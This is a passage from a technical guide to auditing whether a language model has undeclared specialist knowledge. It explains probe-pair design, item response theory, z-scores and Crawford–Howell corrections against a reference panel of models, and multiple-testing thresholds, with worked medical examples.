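When the auditor subtracts one score from the other, faults that lower both by similar amounts mostly cancel, such as often misreading questions or picking option B regardless of content. Lucky guesses also cancel if both items have four options, as does much of the model's general ability.

However, a model with little knowledge of gardening and sport would have a positive pair gap on the examples above even if its medical knowledge were ordinary, so the controls should come from many subjects. The controls also can't correct for refusals, because a model trained to decline medical questions loses points only on the specialist half.

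General ability can also leak back into the gap. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Imagine that the specialist items have a discrimination of 1.5 and the controls 0.5, and that *b* is 0 for both. A model with an ability of 0 gets 50% on each half. A better all-round model, with an ability of 1, gets 82% and 62%. Its pair gap is 20 points, although it has no special knowledge of the domain.

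*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found such differences in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. High-school politics and psychology were among the best subjects at separating strong models from weak ones, while college mathematics and abstract algebra were among the worst. The auditor should therefore compare how weak and strong general models perform on each half of the pair before relying on the gap.

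### Fixing the scoring rule

The auditor should write the scoring rule before seeing any answers. The rule has to specify which answers count as correct and how to treat refusals and answers in the wrong format. Recording refusals and misformatted answers separately lets the auditor check later whether they produced the gap.

Another of Keng and Sun's experiments shows how a careless format can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. They asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 2,990 terms was medical jargon in its context. Half of them were. The general version got 58.8% right, and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, got 53.1%. Of the 368 items that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms that it called jargon. Only the general version got another 197 wrong, and 196 of those were jargon it missed. These counts put UltraMedical about 13 points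 ahead on the real jargon and 24 points behind on the ordinary terms. An auditor who asked only about real jargon would have mistaken UltraMedical's tendency to answer "yes" for medical knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, found that shuffling the options in MMLU, or always putting the right answer under the same letter, changed which models scored higher. It is sensible to run each item in several option orders and average the results. Open-ended questions avoid the problem but need a judge, and if the judge is a language model, it shouldn't be the suspect model.

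### Piloting the items

The next step is to try the items on models known to be specialised and on models that are not. If the items work, the specialised models should have larger pair gaps. A language model probably can't replace this step by predicting which items will separate the two groups. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether 42 models could estimate how well reading questions separated strong from weak students. Asking the models directly was unreliable, and the better method, which used their own answers to the questions, reached a rank correlation of only 0.231.

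A model labelled as specialised isn't necessarily specialised. UltraMedical also scored lower than the general Llama model on definitions of medical terms (74.1% against 76.1%), though that difference could be chance. An auditor who had piloted medical items on these two models might have thrown out good items.

An auditor can check the pilot models by measuring how well they predict text from the domain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models for six domains reduced prediction error on a model's own domain by 22% to 40% on average. This check is useful but incomplete, because a model that predicts medical prose well may still answer medical questions poorly. The auditor could also fine-tune an open model on the facts that the items cover and compare it with the original.

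The pilot results then help the auditor choose items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed every item on which all the models they tested got the same result, because such an item can't distinguish between them. In their statistical model, an item's information at a given ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the probability of getting it right at that ability. An item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item with a 95% chance.

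This rule needs care when the auditor is looking for unusual knowledge, because a specialised model may pass an item that every ordinary model fails. If the pilot included only ordinary models, the auditor would delete the best items in the set.

Some items have negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models tend to get them wrong more often than weaker ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found examples in MMLU. The auditor should reread such items, since the answer key may be wrong.

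Choosing items by their results also exaggerates how good they are. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating items in one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction raised this to 68%. Choosing items with one group of models and confirming them with another is safer. The pilot models should also stay out of the reference panel. Some of the items kept after the pilot are ones on which its ordinary models happened to do badly, so including those models would lower the panel's average gap and make the suspect model look more unusual.

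### Keeping the items secret

If an item has appeared in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers it. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote their new arithmetic problems for this reason. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised the benchmark. The most capable models showed little or no drop.

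Leakage distorts a probe pair most when it affects only one half. If an auditor takes medical questions from a public exam but writes the controls from scratch, a model that has seen the exam will have a larger pair gap. Writing both halves from scratch avoids this, but testing a model through an API still sends the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some finished problems in reserve.

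### True and false statements

An auditor can compare a true statement with a plausible false one, such as "Indapamide tends to raise lithium levels" and "Indapamide tends to lower lithium levels", instead of comparing a specialist question with a general one. Because the technical words are identical, familiarity with the vocabulary won't help a model choose between them.

This design comes from contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly edit test items, usually in ways that changed the right answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reversed the order of two events. Models did worse on the edited items in ten datasets, by up to 25%. The researchers also measured how often a model got every version of an item right. By this measure, a model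 that calls every statement true scores zero on the lithium pair, and one that guesses scores 25%.

The edits have to be subtle enough that matching words doesn't reveal the answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes an early version of a reasoning test in which every false statement mentioned a category missing from the text above it. A rule that answered "true" whenever the category had already appeared got all 800 items right without any reasoning.

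Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has mastered a task. That makes them less useful to an auditor trying to show that a model knows a domain, because passing one pair may show only that the model knows a single fact. They are quick to build, however, at about a person-week for 1,000 items. The auditor would still need matching pairs about unrelated subjects, such as hydrangeas or tennis, since a good general model would tend to do well on true and false statements about any subject.

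### Direct questions and embedded scenarios

An auditor can ask about lithium directly, or write as a customer who mentions lithium while asking which tablets to buy for swollen ankles. The second version is closer to ordinary use and tests whether the model supplies the relevant knowledge without a direct question.

The closest published parallel, the Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026), describes a library of 20 probes for checking what developers declare about a system's ethics, biases and consultation with the public. Some probes ask about a topic directly, and others hide it in a realistic task, such as drafting a reply to a customer, to see which value comes first. In the first comparison, of Claude and Gemini, the direct and hidden versions received different ratings in five of nine cases. Nine cases rated by hand are too few to establish a rate, and a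 model's account of its values may differ from its behaviour for reasons that don't apply to facts about drugs. Still, the result is a reason to include both versions. The library's record-keeping is also worth copying. Each probe comes with a description, written in advance, of what a revealing answer and an evasive one would look like, and each raw answer is stored with a code that exposes later changes.

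An embedded item needs a control that is also embedded, such as a question from a customer who mentions pink hydrangeas while asking about fertiliser. Otherwise the specialist item is longer than the control and requires an extra step, so a change in the gap between the two may only reflect the wording.

### Building items from raw text

Writing hundreds of items by hand takes time, and a language model that writes them may introduce its own errors. Sharma and colleagues developed a way to turn a collection of texts into test items without a language model writing any of them. They used academic papers:

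1. Extract about 300 key phrases from the abstracts, such as "reinforcement learning", and merge near-duplicates.
2. Find sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase, using a small program that compares texts.
3. List the words that are typical of those sentences, excluding words that are common across the whole domain.
4. Cut each sentence off just before one of these words. The model has to supply the missing word.

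One biology sentence about the spread of disease stops after "in highly coupled", and the missing word is "metapopulation". The score is the missing word's rank among the model's possible continuations, so a model gets some credit if the right word is its third choice. If a word has several pieces, the score is the average rank of its pieces.

To check the method, the researchers took 281 items by hand from a textbook on deep learning. Across six models, the average ranks on the automatic and handmade items had a correlation of 0.99. A generally better model will tend to do better on both sets, so this correlation doesn't show that the items isolate knowledge of the domain. A second experiment is more convincing evidence that they do. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on different subjects and tested them on artificial intelligence. Copies trained on related subjects, such as computational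 linguistics, did better than copies trained on unrelated ones, such as materials science.

The handmade items covered only artificial intelligence, and Claude wrote the items for the other three domains. The tests included only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs the model's ranking of possible next words, which many commercial services don't provide in full. With only the model's answers, an auditor could count exact completions but couldn't give partial credit. As a control, the auditor could run the same steps on general text, matching the sentences on length and the missing words on rarity.

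Its main advantage is that the auditor can produce new items from recent text whenever the old ones may have leaked.

### Letting a model propose the domains

For all these methods, the auditor must already have thought of the domain. Automated capability discovery can suggest domains the auditor has missed. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model, the "scientist", to generate tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task with instructions and a scoring method, and adjusts its difficulty. The program discards the proposal if it is too similar to an existing one. The subject then attempts the task several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

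With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about $0.10 each, ranging from puzzles to legal interpretation. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it produced 2,873, some on more unusual subjects such as quantum-inspired biology. The domains therefore depend on the model proposing them, so an auditor should use several models. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) continues this approach and also adapts the tasks' difficulty as the search proceeds.

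The people who checked the GPT-4o tasks for Lu and colleagues judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their marking largely agreed with the automatic marking (F1 score 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on very difficult tasks. This is a problem for specialist knowledge, where the hardest items may matter most and a layperson can't easily spot a confident mistake. One of the successes the paper highlights also seems doubtful. The task asks GPT-4o to identify a solid from three views, but the solid appears to be 7 units tall in the front view and 5 in the side view.

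Afkanpour and colleagues checked their mathematics tasks by solving 180 of them by hand. The generated solution was wrong in eight cases, and the automatic check caught seven of these but also rejected 14 correct solutions. Many tasks were too similar to one another, and some referred to earlier tasks that the subject model wouldn't have seen. Error rates could be higher in medicine or law, where answers are harder to verify.

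To save time, Afkanpour and colleagues' system can use the results so far to choose each new topic. For finding a model's strengths, they suggest favouring topics whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. An auditor could apply this rule to pair gaps instead of raw scores. But searching many topics will find some large gaps by chance, so the tasks that first suggested a domain shouldn't also be used as evidence for it. The auditor should check whether the documentation mentions the domain, have a specialist write new pairs, and give those to both the suspect model and the reference panel.

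## How is a z-score against a reference baseline computed?

Once the suspect model and the reference panel have answered the same probe pairs, the auditor has two percentages for each model: *S*, its accuracy on the specialist items, and *C*, its accuracy on the controls. The pair gap is

*G* = *S* − *C*

and the z-score is

*z* = (*G* − *m*) / *s*

where *G* is the suspect's pair gap, *m* is the mean of the panel's pair gaps and *s* is their standard deviation. To get *s*, the auditor squares each panel model's distance from *m*, adds up the squares, divides the total by one less than the number of models, and takes the square root. The suspect's own gap stays out of both *m* and *s*.

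The hypothetical panel below has eight models.

| Model | Controls correct | Medical items correct | Pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| B | 85% | 77% | −8 |
| C | 85% | 73% | −12 |
| D | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| E | 75% | 61% | −14 |
| F | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| G | 85% | 79% | −6 |
| H | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Suspect | 80% | 82% | +2 |

The panel's mean gap is −10, so the medical items are harder than the controls for ordinary models. The squared distances from the mean add up to 112, and dividing by 7 gives a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The suspect's gap is 12 points above the mean, so its z-score is 3. Model D scores higher than the suspect on the medical items, but it also scores much higher on the controls.

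### Correcting for a small panel

If pair gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the auditor knows its true mean and standard deviation, only 0.13% of ordinary models will have a z-score above 3. Here the auditor has only estimates of both from eight models, and another eight could easily have given a standard deviation of 3 or 5.5. Small samples also give a standard deviation that is too low more often than too high, and a low estimate inflates z.

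Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty when they compare one patient with a handful of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace the usual solution to a 1981 formula from biology, which Crawford and Howell popularised in neuropsychology in 1998. It replaces z with

*t* = (*G* − *m*) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*))

where *n* is the number of models in the panel. The auditor looks this value up in a t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The term 1/*n* allows for error in the panel's mean, and the t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the bell curve, allows for error in its standard deviation.

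For the suspect, *t* = 12 / (4 × √1.125) = 2.83 on 7 degrees of freedom. The one-sided p-value is about 0.013, roughly ten times the 0.0013 in the normal table. It estimates the share of ordinary models that would have a larger gap than the suspect, so the auditor should expect about one such model in 80, not one in 740. The correction matters less as the panel grows:

| Panel size | One-sided p-value when z = 3 |
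|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.0043 |
| 50 | 0.0023 |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 0.0013 |

These p-values are for a single domain that the auditor chose in advance, and an auditor who tests many domains needs a stricter standard.

The z-score is still a useful measure of how far the suspect is from the panel, because its scale doesn't depend on the panel's size. Rittmo and McIntosh also give a method for calculating its confidence interval. For the suspect, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.7. At the lower end, about one ordinary model in ten would have a larger gap, and at the upper end almost none would. Reporting "z = 3" without the size of the panel would therefore be misleading.

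However, a bigger panel can't make up for a small effect. In most experiments, more data shrinks the standard error, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes detectable. In this design, as Rittmo and McIntosh point out, more controls only improve the estimate of how much ordinary cases vary. If ordinary models differ by 4 points, a suspect 4 points above the mean will look ordinary against a panel of any size.

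The pair gap is a difference between two scores, and neuropsychologists have tests for that too. They want to know whether a patient's scores on two tasks are unusually far apart, which may suggest that the tasks depend on separate abilities. When both tasks use the same scale, the test is

*t* = [(*S* − *m*ₛ) − (*C* − *m*꜀)] / √[(*s*ₛ² + *s*꜀² − 2*r* *s*ₛ*s*꜀) × (1 + 1/*n*)]

where *m*ₛ, *m*꜀, *s*ₛ and *s*꜀ are the panel's means and standard deviations on the two tasks and *r* is the correlation between them. The formula looks more complicated but gives exactly the same answer as applying the Crawford–Howell formula to the pair gaps.

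An unusual score on one task doesn't imply an unusual gap between two tasks. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of DF, a patient whose brain damage affected her ability to recognise shapes by sight. Small objects usually feel heavier than large ones of the same weight, and researchers measured how strongly DF experienced this illusion by sight and by touch. Compared with 28 controls, she was unusually resistant to the visual illusion (z = −1.75, one-sided p = 0.048). She was also somewhat resistant to the illusion by touch, and the difference between the two was unremarkable (p = 0.32). Similarly, a model with a very high medical score may have an ordinary pair gap.

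An auditor who marks the medical answers out of ten and the controls as right or wrong would have to convert both to z-scores before subtracting. The difference then no longer follows a t-distribution. Crawford and Garthwaite published an approximate test for this case in 2005, but it can produce false positives when a case is extreme on both tasks. In one simulation with scores 8 standard deviations from the mean, the error rate reached 35%. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend a later Bayesian version. Scoring both halves of the pair the same way is simpler and avoids the problem.

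### Uncertainty from the choice of questions

Another set of medical questions would have given each model a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. For items that are either right or wrong, the standard error of a model's accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *k* is the number of items. With 500 items and an accuracy of 70%, this is 2.05 percentage points. The pair gap combines two such scores, so its standard error is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or about 2.9 points.

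The panel's gaps already contain the error from the choice of questions, so the auditor shouldn't add it to the panel's standard deviation. Part of this error also cancels, because if the auditor happens to pick hard medical questions, every model's gap falls and the suspect's distance from the mean barely changes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the noise in the difference between two models is about as large as the noise in one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' results on individual questions, so about half the variance from the choice of questions cancels.

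On that assumption, around 2 points of noise remain in each gap. The panel's standard deviation of 4 then combines this noise with a true spread between models of about 3.4 points (the two are combined by adding their squares). With unlimited items, the suspect's z-score would rise from 3 to about 3.5. With only 100 items in each half, it would fall to about 2.1, even though the suspect's medical knowledge was the same. A short test therefore tends to make a specialised model harder to detect, provided the panel takes the same short test. If the suspect answered 100 items and the panel 500, the suspect's gap would be noisier than the standard deviation allows for, and the risk of a false positive would rise.

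Miller also uses a z-score, but it divides the difference between two models by its standard error. With 50,000 items in each half, that calculation could show that model B's gap of −8 is almost certainly higher than model H's gap of −10. B would still not be unusual, because it is only half a standard deviation above the panel's mean. Given enough items, an auditor who mistakenly divides by the standard error will flag almost every model that is even slightly above average.

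The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about lithium are not independent, because a model that knows the drug well will tend to get most of them right. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while a version that accounted for correlation between questions about the same passage gave 1.34. An auditor who runs each item in several wordings or option orders should likewise count all versions of an item as one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

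*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models by fitting all their scores together, which suits a panel. But the fit uses a single average for how alike related questions are. If the lithium questions overlap heavily and the antibiotic questions don't, it makes sense to check the result against Miller's formula, which doesn't need that average.

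A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and asking each question several times reduces this noise. In an example from Miller in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats could never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Repeats may help more when the models being compared answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical comparison can detect a difference of 11 points if it ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points if it uses the pairing and averages several answers.

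Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, setting the temperature to zero could make it right every time, so the auditor would be measuring different behaviour. Lowering the temperature also tends to replace variation in the answers to each question with larger differences between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

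### Adjusting for general ability

The suspect scores exactly the panel's average on the controls, so high general ability can't explain its gap. Suppose a stronger general-purpose model gets 95% of the controls and 92% of the medical items. Its gap is −3 and its z-score is 1.75, even though it may have no particular strength in medicine. It had more room to improve on the medical items because control scores were already near their ceiling. Within the panel, too, models with high control scores tend to have smaller deficits in medicine.

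General ability accounts for much of the difference between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in another collection of results. Both used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first study kept one factor and the second up to three. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the largest factor explained as much variance as 9.5 separate benchmarks, compared with 1.8 for random data, and the second largest fell below the random level.

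That general factor may largely reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor models borrowed from human psychology miss this because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns fitted public leaderboard results with a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. This removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better. Many developers don't publish model size, so auditors can't always adjust for it directly and have to use the control score as a proxy.

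Specific abilities can survive such an adjustment. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains, partly to see whether their shared creativity factor was just general ability. Statistically removing fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, reduced the factor's share of the variance only from 81.5% to 76.8%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, although its benchmarks were otherwise strongly related. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

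The most direct adjustment is to predict each model's specialist score from its control score. A straight line through the eight panel models gives

expected *S* = 70 + 1.4 × (*C* − 80)

so each extra point on the controls goes with 1.4 extra points in medicine. The panel models lie around this line with a standard deviation of 2.83 points (dividing by *n* − 2 this time, because the line uses up a second degree of freedom). The test statistic for a suspect is

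*t* = (*S* − expected *S*) / (2.83 × √(1 + 1/8 + (*C* − 80)²/400))

on 6 degrees of freedom. The 400 is the sum of the panel's squared distances from its mean control score. The last term makes the test more cautious for a suspect whose general ability is far from the panel's average, where the line is less reliable.

Another method is to convert both accuracies to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 95% to 97% counts for more than going from 50% to 52%. The table compares the methods for the original suspect, the strong generalist, and a third model with the same control score as the generalist but a higher medical score. All figures include the small-panel correction.

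| Model | Controls | Medical items | *t* from pair gap | *t* from straight line | *t* from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suspect | 80% | 82% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Strong generalist | 95% | 92% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third model | 95% | 97% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

Both adjustments make the original suspect more unusual and the generalist quite ordinary. They disagree sharply about the third model, which differs from the generalist by only 25 correct answers out of 500. Those answers matter a great deal on the log-odds scale because the third model makes 15 medical errors, compared with the generalist's 40. But log-odds are very noisy near the ceiling, and the panel's standard deviation doesn't reflect that noise because it comes mostly from models that score well below the ceiling. The straight line has a different weakness here, since no panel model scored above 90% on the controls.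 The best response would be to write harder items and add stronger models to the panel. If that isn't possible, the auditor should at least have chosen the method before seeing the results.

Ceiling effects are a problem even without an adjustment. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, a study of patients with a disease resembling Huntington's, found that tasks nearly every healthy person could do gave heavily skewed control scores. It warns that this skew raises the risk of false positives, especially with 20 or fewer controls, and most panels of language models will probably be about that small.

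Each adjustment also uses up a degree of freedom. Rittmo and McIntosh suggest, as a rule of thumb, including an extra variable only if its correlation with the score of interest is above 0.3. In this example, the control score's correlation with the pair gap is 0.76, well above that threshold. Adding release date, size and number of languages would leave only three degrees of freedom.

An auditor with results on individual items from many models could separate general from specific ability in one step. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which divides the variation in each item between a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. Medicine could have its own factor in the same way. The method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which the paper considers unlikely for real capabilities. It would also need far more than eight models.

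### The closest published procedure

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed something very close to the straight-line method for a different purpose. They wanted to find models whose scores on a public benchmark were misleadingly high, for instance because the models had seen the questions in training. Their procedure compares the benchmark with a second one that tests the same skill:

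1. Test 20 reference models on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the score on the public benchmark from the score on the second one.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect's score, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions to see how far the difference could be due to chance.

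In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the public one, but the model gets 72%, an excess of 35 points. An auditor could use the same procedure with specialist items in place of the public benchmark and controls in place of the second. A curve can fit a ceiling better than a straight line, and resampling both models and questions accounts for the uncertainty from both the panel's size and the choice of items. But the method needs a fairly large panel, since eight points would hardly determine a curve.

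The results also show how much it matters that the two sets match. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k with another mathematics benchmark, the small model Phi-2 scored 36 points more than expected. They suspect that the gap came mainly from the answer format rather than from leaked questions. GSM8k lets a model reason before answering, while the other benchmark required an immediate answer, and Phi-2's training had concentrated on reasoning.

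### Choosing the baseline

For most purposes, the panel should consist of general-purpose models of similar size and release date. Size matters because of the general factor, and release date matters because newer models tend to have better training data and methods. The models should also be as independent as possible, since eight models trained on much the same data don't provide eight separate comparisons.

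Auditors will sometimes disagree about which models count as similar, but they can check whether the choice changes the result. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia* used the Crawford–Howell approach to compare people who have trouble recognising faces with younger controls, older controls and both groups combined, and reached the same conclusions each time. An auditor could similarly compare the suspect model with models matched on size, models matched on date, and both groups combined. If the suspect model is unusual in only one comparison, the report should include all three.

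The auditor can also use the suspect's own base model as a baseline, if the vendor has named it, to check whether a strength appeared during fine-tuning. Suppose the base model has a medical gap of −9 and the suspect +2. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of that 11-point difference would be about 2.9 points with 500 items in each half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the base model's gap were +1, the suspect would probably have inherited its strength, and the auditor should check the base model's documentation as well as the vendor's. The auditor can't compute a panel z-score from this comparison because a single reference model has no spread.

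Base models also complicate the test. Many haven't learned to follow instructions, so they may lose marks for continuing the question instead of answering it. Putting a few solved examples before each question usually helps, and Dekoninck and colleagues used five.

Models that their developers openly describe as medical can serve as positive controls, meaning cases where the test should find something. They also give the result a scale, since a suspect model's gap of +2 is close to the average for declared specialists if that average is +3, but far below it if the average is +25.

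A case in which the test should find nothing is equally useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples of answers from the same model, alongside positive controls. An auditor could enter one panel model twice under different names. If its two gaps differ by 6 points, a 6-point difference between two separate models means very little.

### Panels with outliers

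Declared specialists should stay out of the panel, because a single specialist can make the suspect's gap look normal. If the developer of model H had quietly trained it on medical text, so that its gap was +10 instead of −10, the panel's mean would rise to −7.5 and its standard deviation would double to about 8.1. The suspect's z-score would drop from 3 to 1.2.

A median-based z-score is less sensitive to this. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the panel's gaps from their own median:

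*z*ₘₑ𝒹 = (*G* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the gaps follow a bell curve. With the altered model H, the median gap is −9 and the MAD is 4, so the suspect's score is 11 / 5.93, or about 1.9, compared with 2.7 in the original panel. The outlier still makes the suspect look less unusual, but its effect is much smaller than before.

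Medians, however, discard much of the information in the data, so with eight models the MAD can change a lot when one model leaves the panel. The Crawford–Howell correction doesn't apply to them, and they aren't always more accurate. Piovesana (2014) compared ordinary z-scores, the Crawford–Howell test and a median-based z-score on seven psychological tests with skewed scores. With adequate samples, the ordinary z-score made the fewest errors, although it too was considerably wrong when the skew was severe. It seems sensible to use the ordinary score as the main result and investigate any large difference between it and the median-based score.

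The auditor can also look for outliers by treating each panel model in turn as the suspect and comparing it with the other seven. In the original panel, model D has the largest gap, with a z-score of 2.0, or a *t* of 1.9 after correction, which is not very surprising for the highest of eight. The altered model H would have a z-score of 4.6 and would deserve a closer look.

Removing such models takes judgement, because each high-scoring model removed from the panel makes the next suspect look more unusual. When Dekoninck and colleagues ran this check on their 20 reference models, they found signs of inflated scores in several. They dropped one, an early Mistral model, but kept two Llama models that they thought were very probably affected, to avoid raising the false positive rate. An auditor who removes a model should report the result with and without it.

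### Relative and absolute standards

Comparison with a panel can reveal only knowledge that the panel's models lack. If all nine models in the example had trained on the same medical textbook and gained 5 points on the specialist items, every pair gap would have risen by 5 and the suspect's z-score would still be 3. A model whose gap matched the panel's new average of −5 would have a z-score of zero, however much medical knowledge it had. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which measures score inflation only relative to any inflation the reference models share.

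Educational and psychological testing has long interpreted a person's score by comparing it with the scores of a reference group. *Developing Norm-Referenced Standardized Tests* (1989) explains that a test's norms describe how a representative group performed on it, and gives the example of a baby whose score on a developmental scale is meaningful only when compared with other babies' scores. In a driving test, by contrast, the examiner passes anyone who drives safely, regardless of how other candidates perform.

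For medicine, an absolute standard might be the pass mark of a professional exam. If the medical items came from an exam with a pass mark of 65%, the suspect and five of the eight panel models would pass, but only the suspect would have an unusual z-score. A smaller model that got 60% of the controls and 62% of the medical items would fail, even though it would have the same pair gap as the suspect and the same z-score of 3.

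The right standard depends partly on the model card. If the card describes the model as general-purpose, only an unusual strength in medicine would be undeclared, so a z-score is the right measure. But a card that describes a model only as a shop's customer-service assistant implies no medical knowledge, so that model has an undeclared capability if it passes the exam, even if every similar model would pass too.

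Examiners set pass marks for people, who have usually also had supervised practice and other assessments, so a model that reaches the mark may still be poor at clinical work. Each mark also applies only to a particular exam. An auditor who writes new questions to avoid leaked ones can't just reuse the 65% pass mark, and would need practitioners to sit the new questions or judge how many of them a barely competent colleague should get right.

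## Where should the threshold lie, and how many false alarms follow?

The retailer's auditor knew to test medicine because an employee had noticed the model's medical answers. An auditor without such a clue has to test many domains, and each additional test raises the chance of flagging an ordinary model. The threshold for a flag therefore has to rise with the number of domains tested, but a higher threshold also misses more of the models that are specialised.

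### Testing many domains

Suppose the auditor flags every z-score above 2. If the auditor knows the true mean and spread of ordinary models, such a model has a 2.3% chance of passing that mark in any one domain. Over ten independent domains, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ ≈ 21%

With a panel of only eight models, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% in one domain, and the chance of at least one across ten domains is about 40%. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the same 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level, and 54% for fifteen.

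Real domains aren't independent. If the same controls serve all ten, a model that happens to do badly on them will have a larger pair gap in every domain. The chance of at least one false alarm is then lower than it would be with independent domains, but false alarms will tend to come in groups. An auditor who gets five flags at once should check the controls first.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For ten domains and an overall rate of 5%, the auditor flags a score only if its p-value is below 0.005. Equivalently, the auditor can multiply each p-value by ten and keep the 5% threshold. The suspect in the eight-model example had a p-value of 0.013, which becomes 0.13, so the auditor would no longer flag its medical score. The table gives the z-score threshold after the correction.

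| Panel size | One domain | Ten domains | Fifty domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

A small panel is a much bigger handicap when the auditor tests many domains. The larger thresholds also depend on the far tail of the bell curve, and eight models are too few to show whether real pair gaps follow the curve that far out.

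Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, avoid the bell curve altogether. They want to know which documents a developer trained a model on, so they give each document a score and compare it with the scores of *n* documents that the developer certainly didn't use. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

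With a panel of eight models, this formula can't give a p-value below 1/9, or about 0.11, however large the suspect's gap is. The auditor would need 199 reference models to reach 0.005. The figure of 0.013 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

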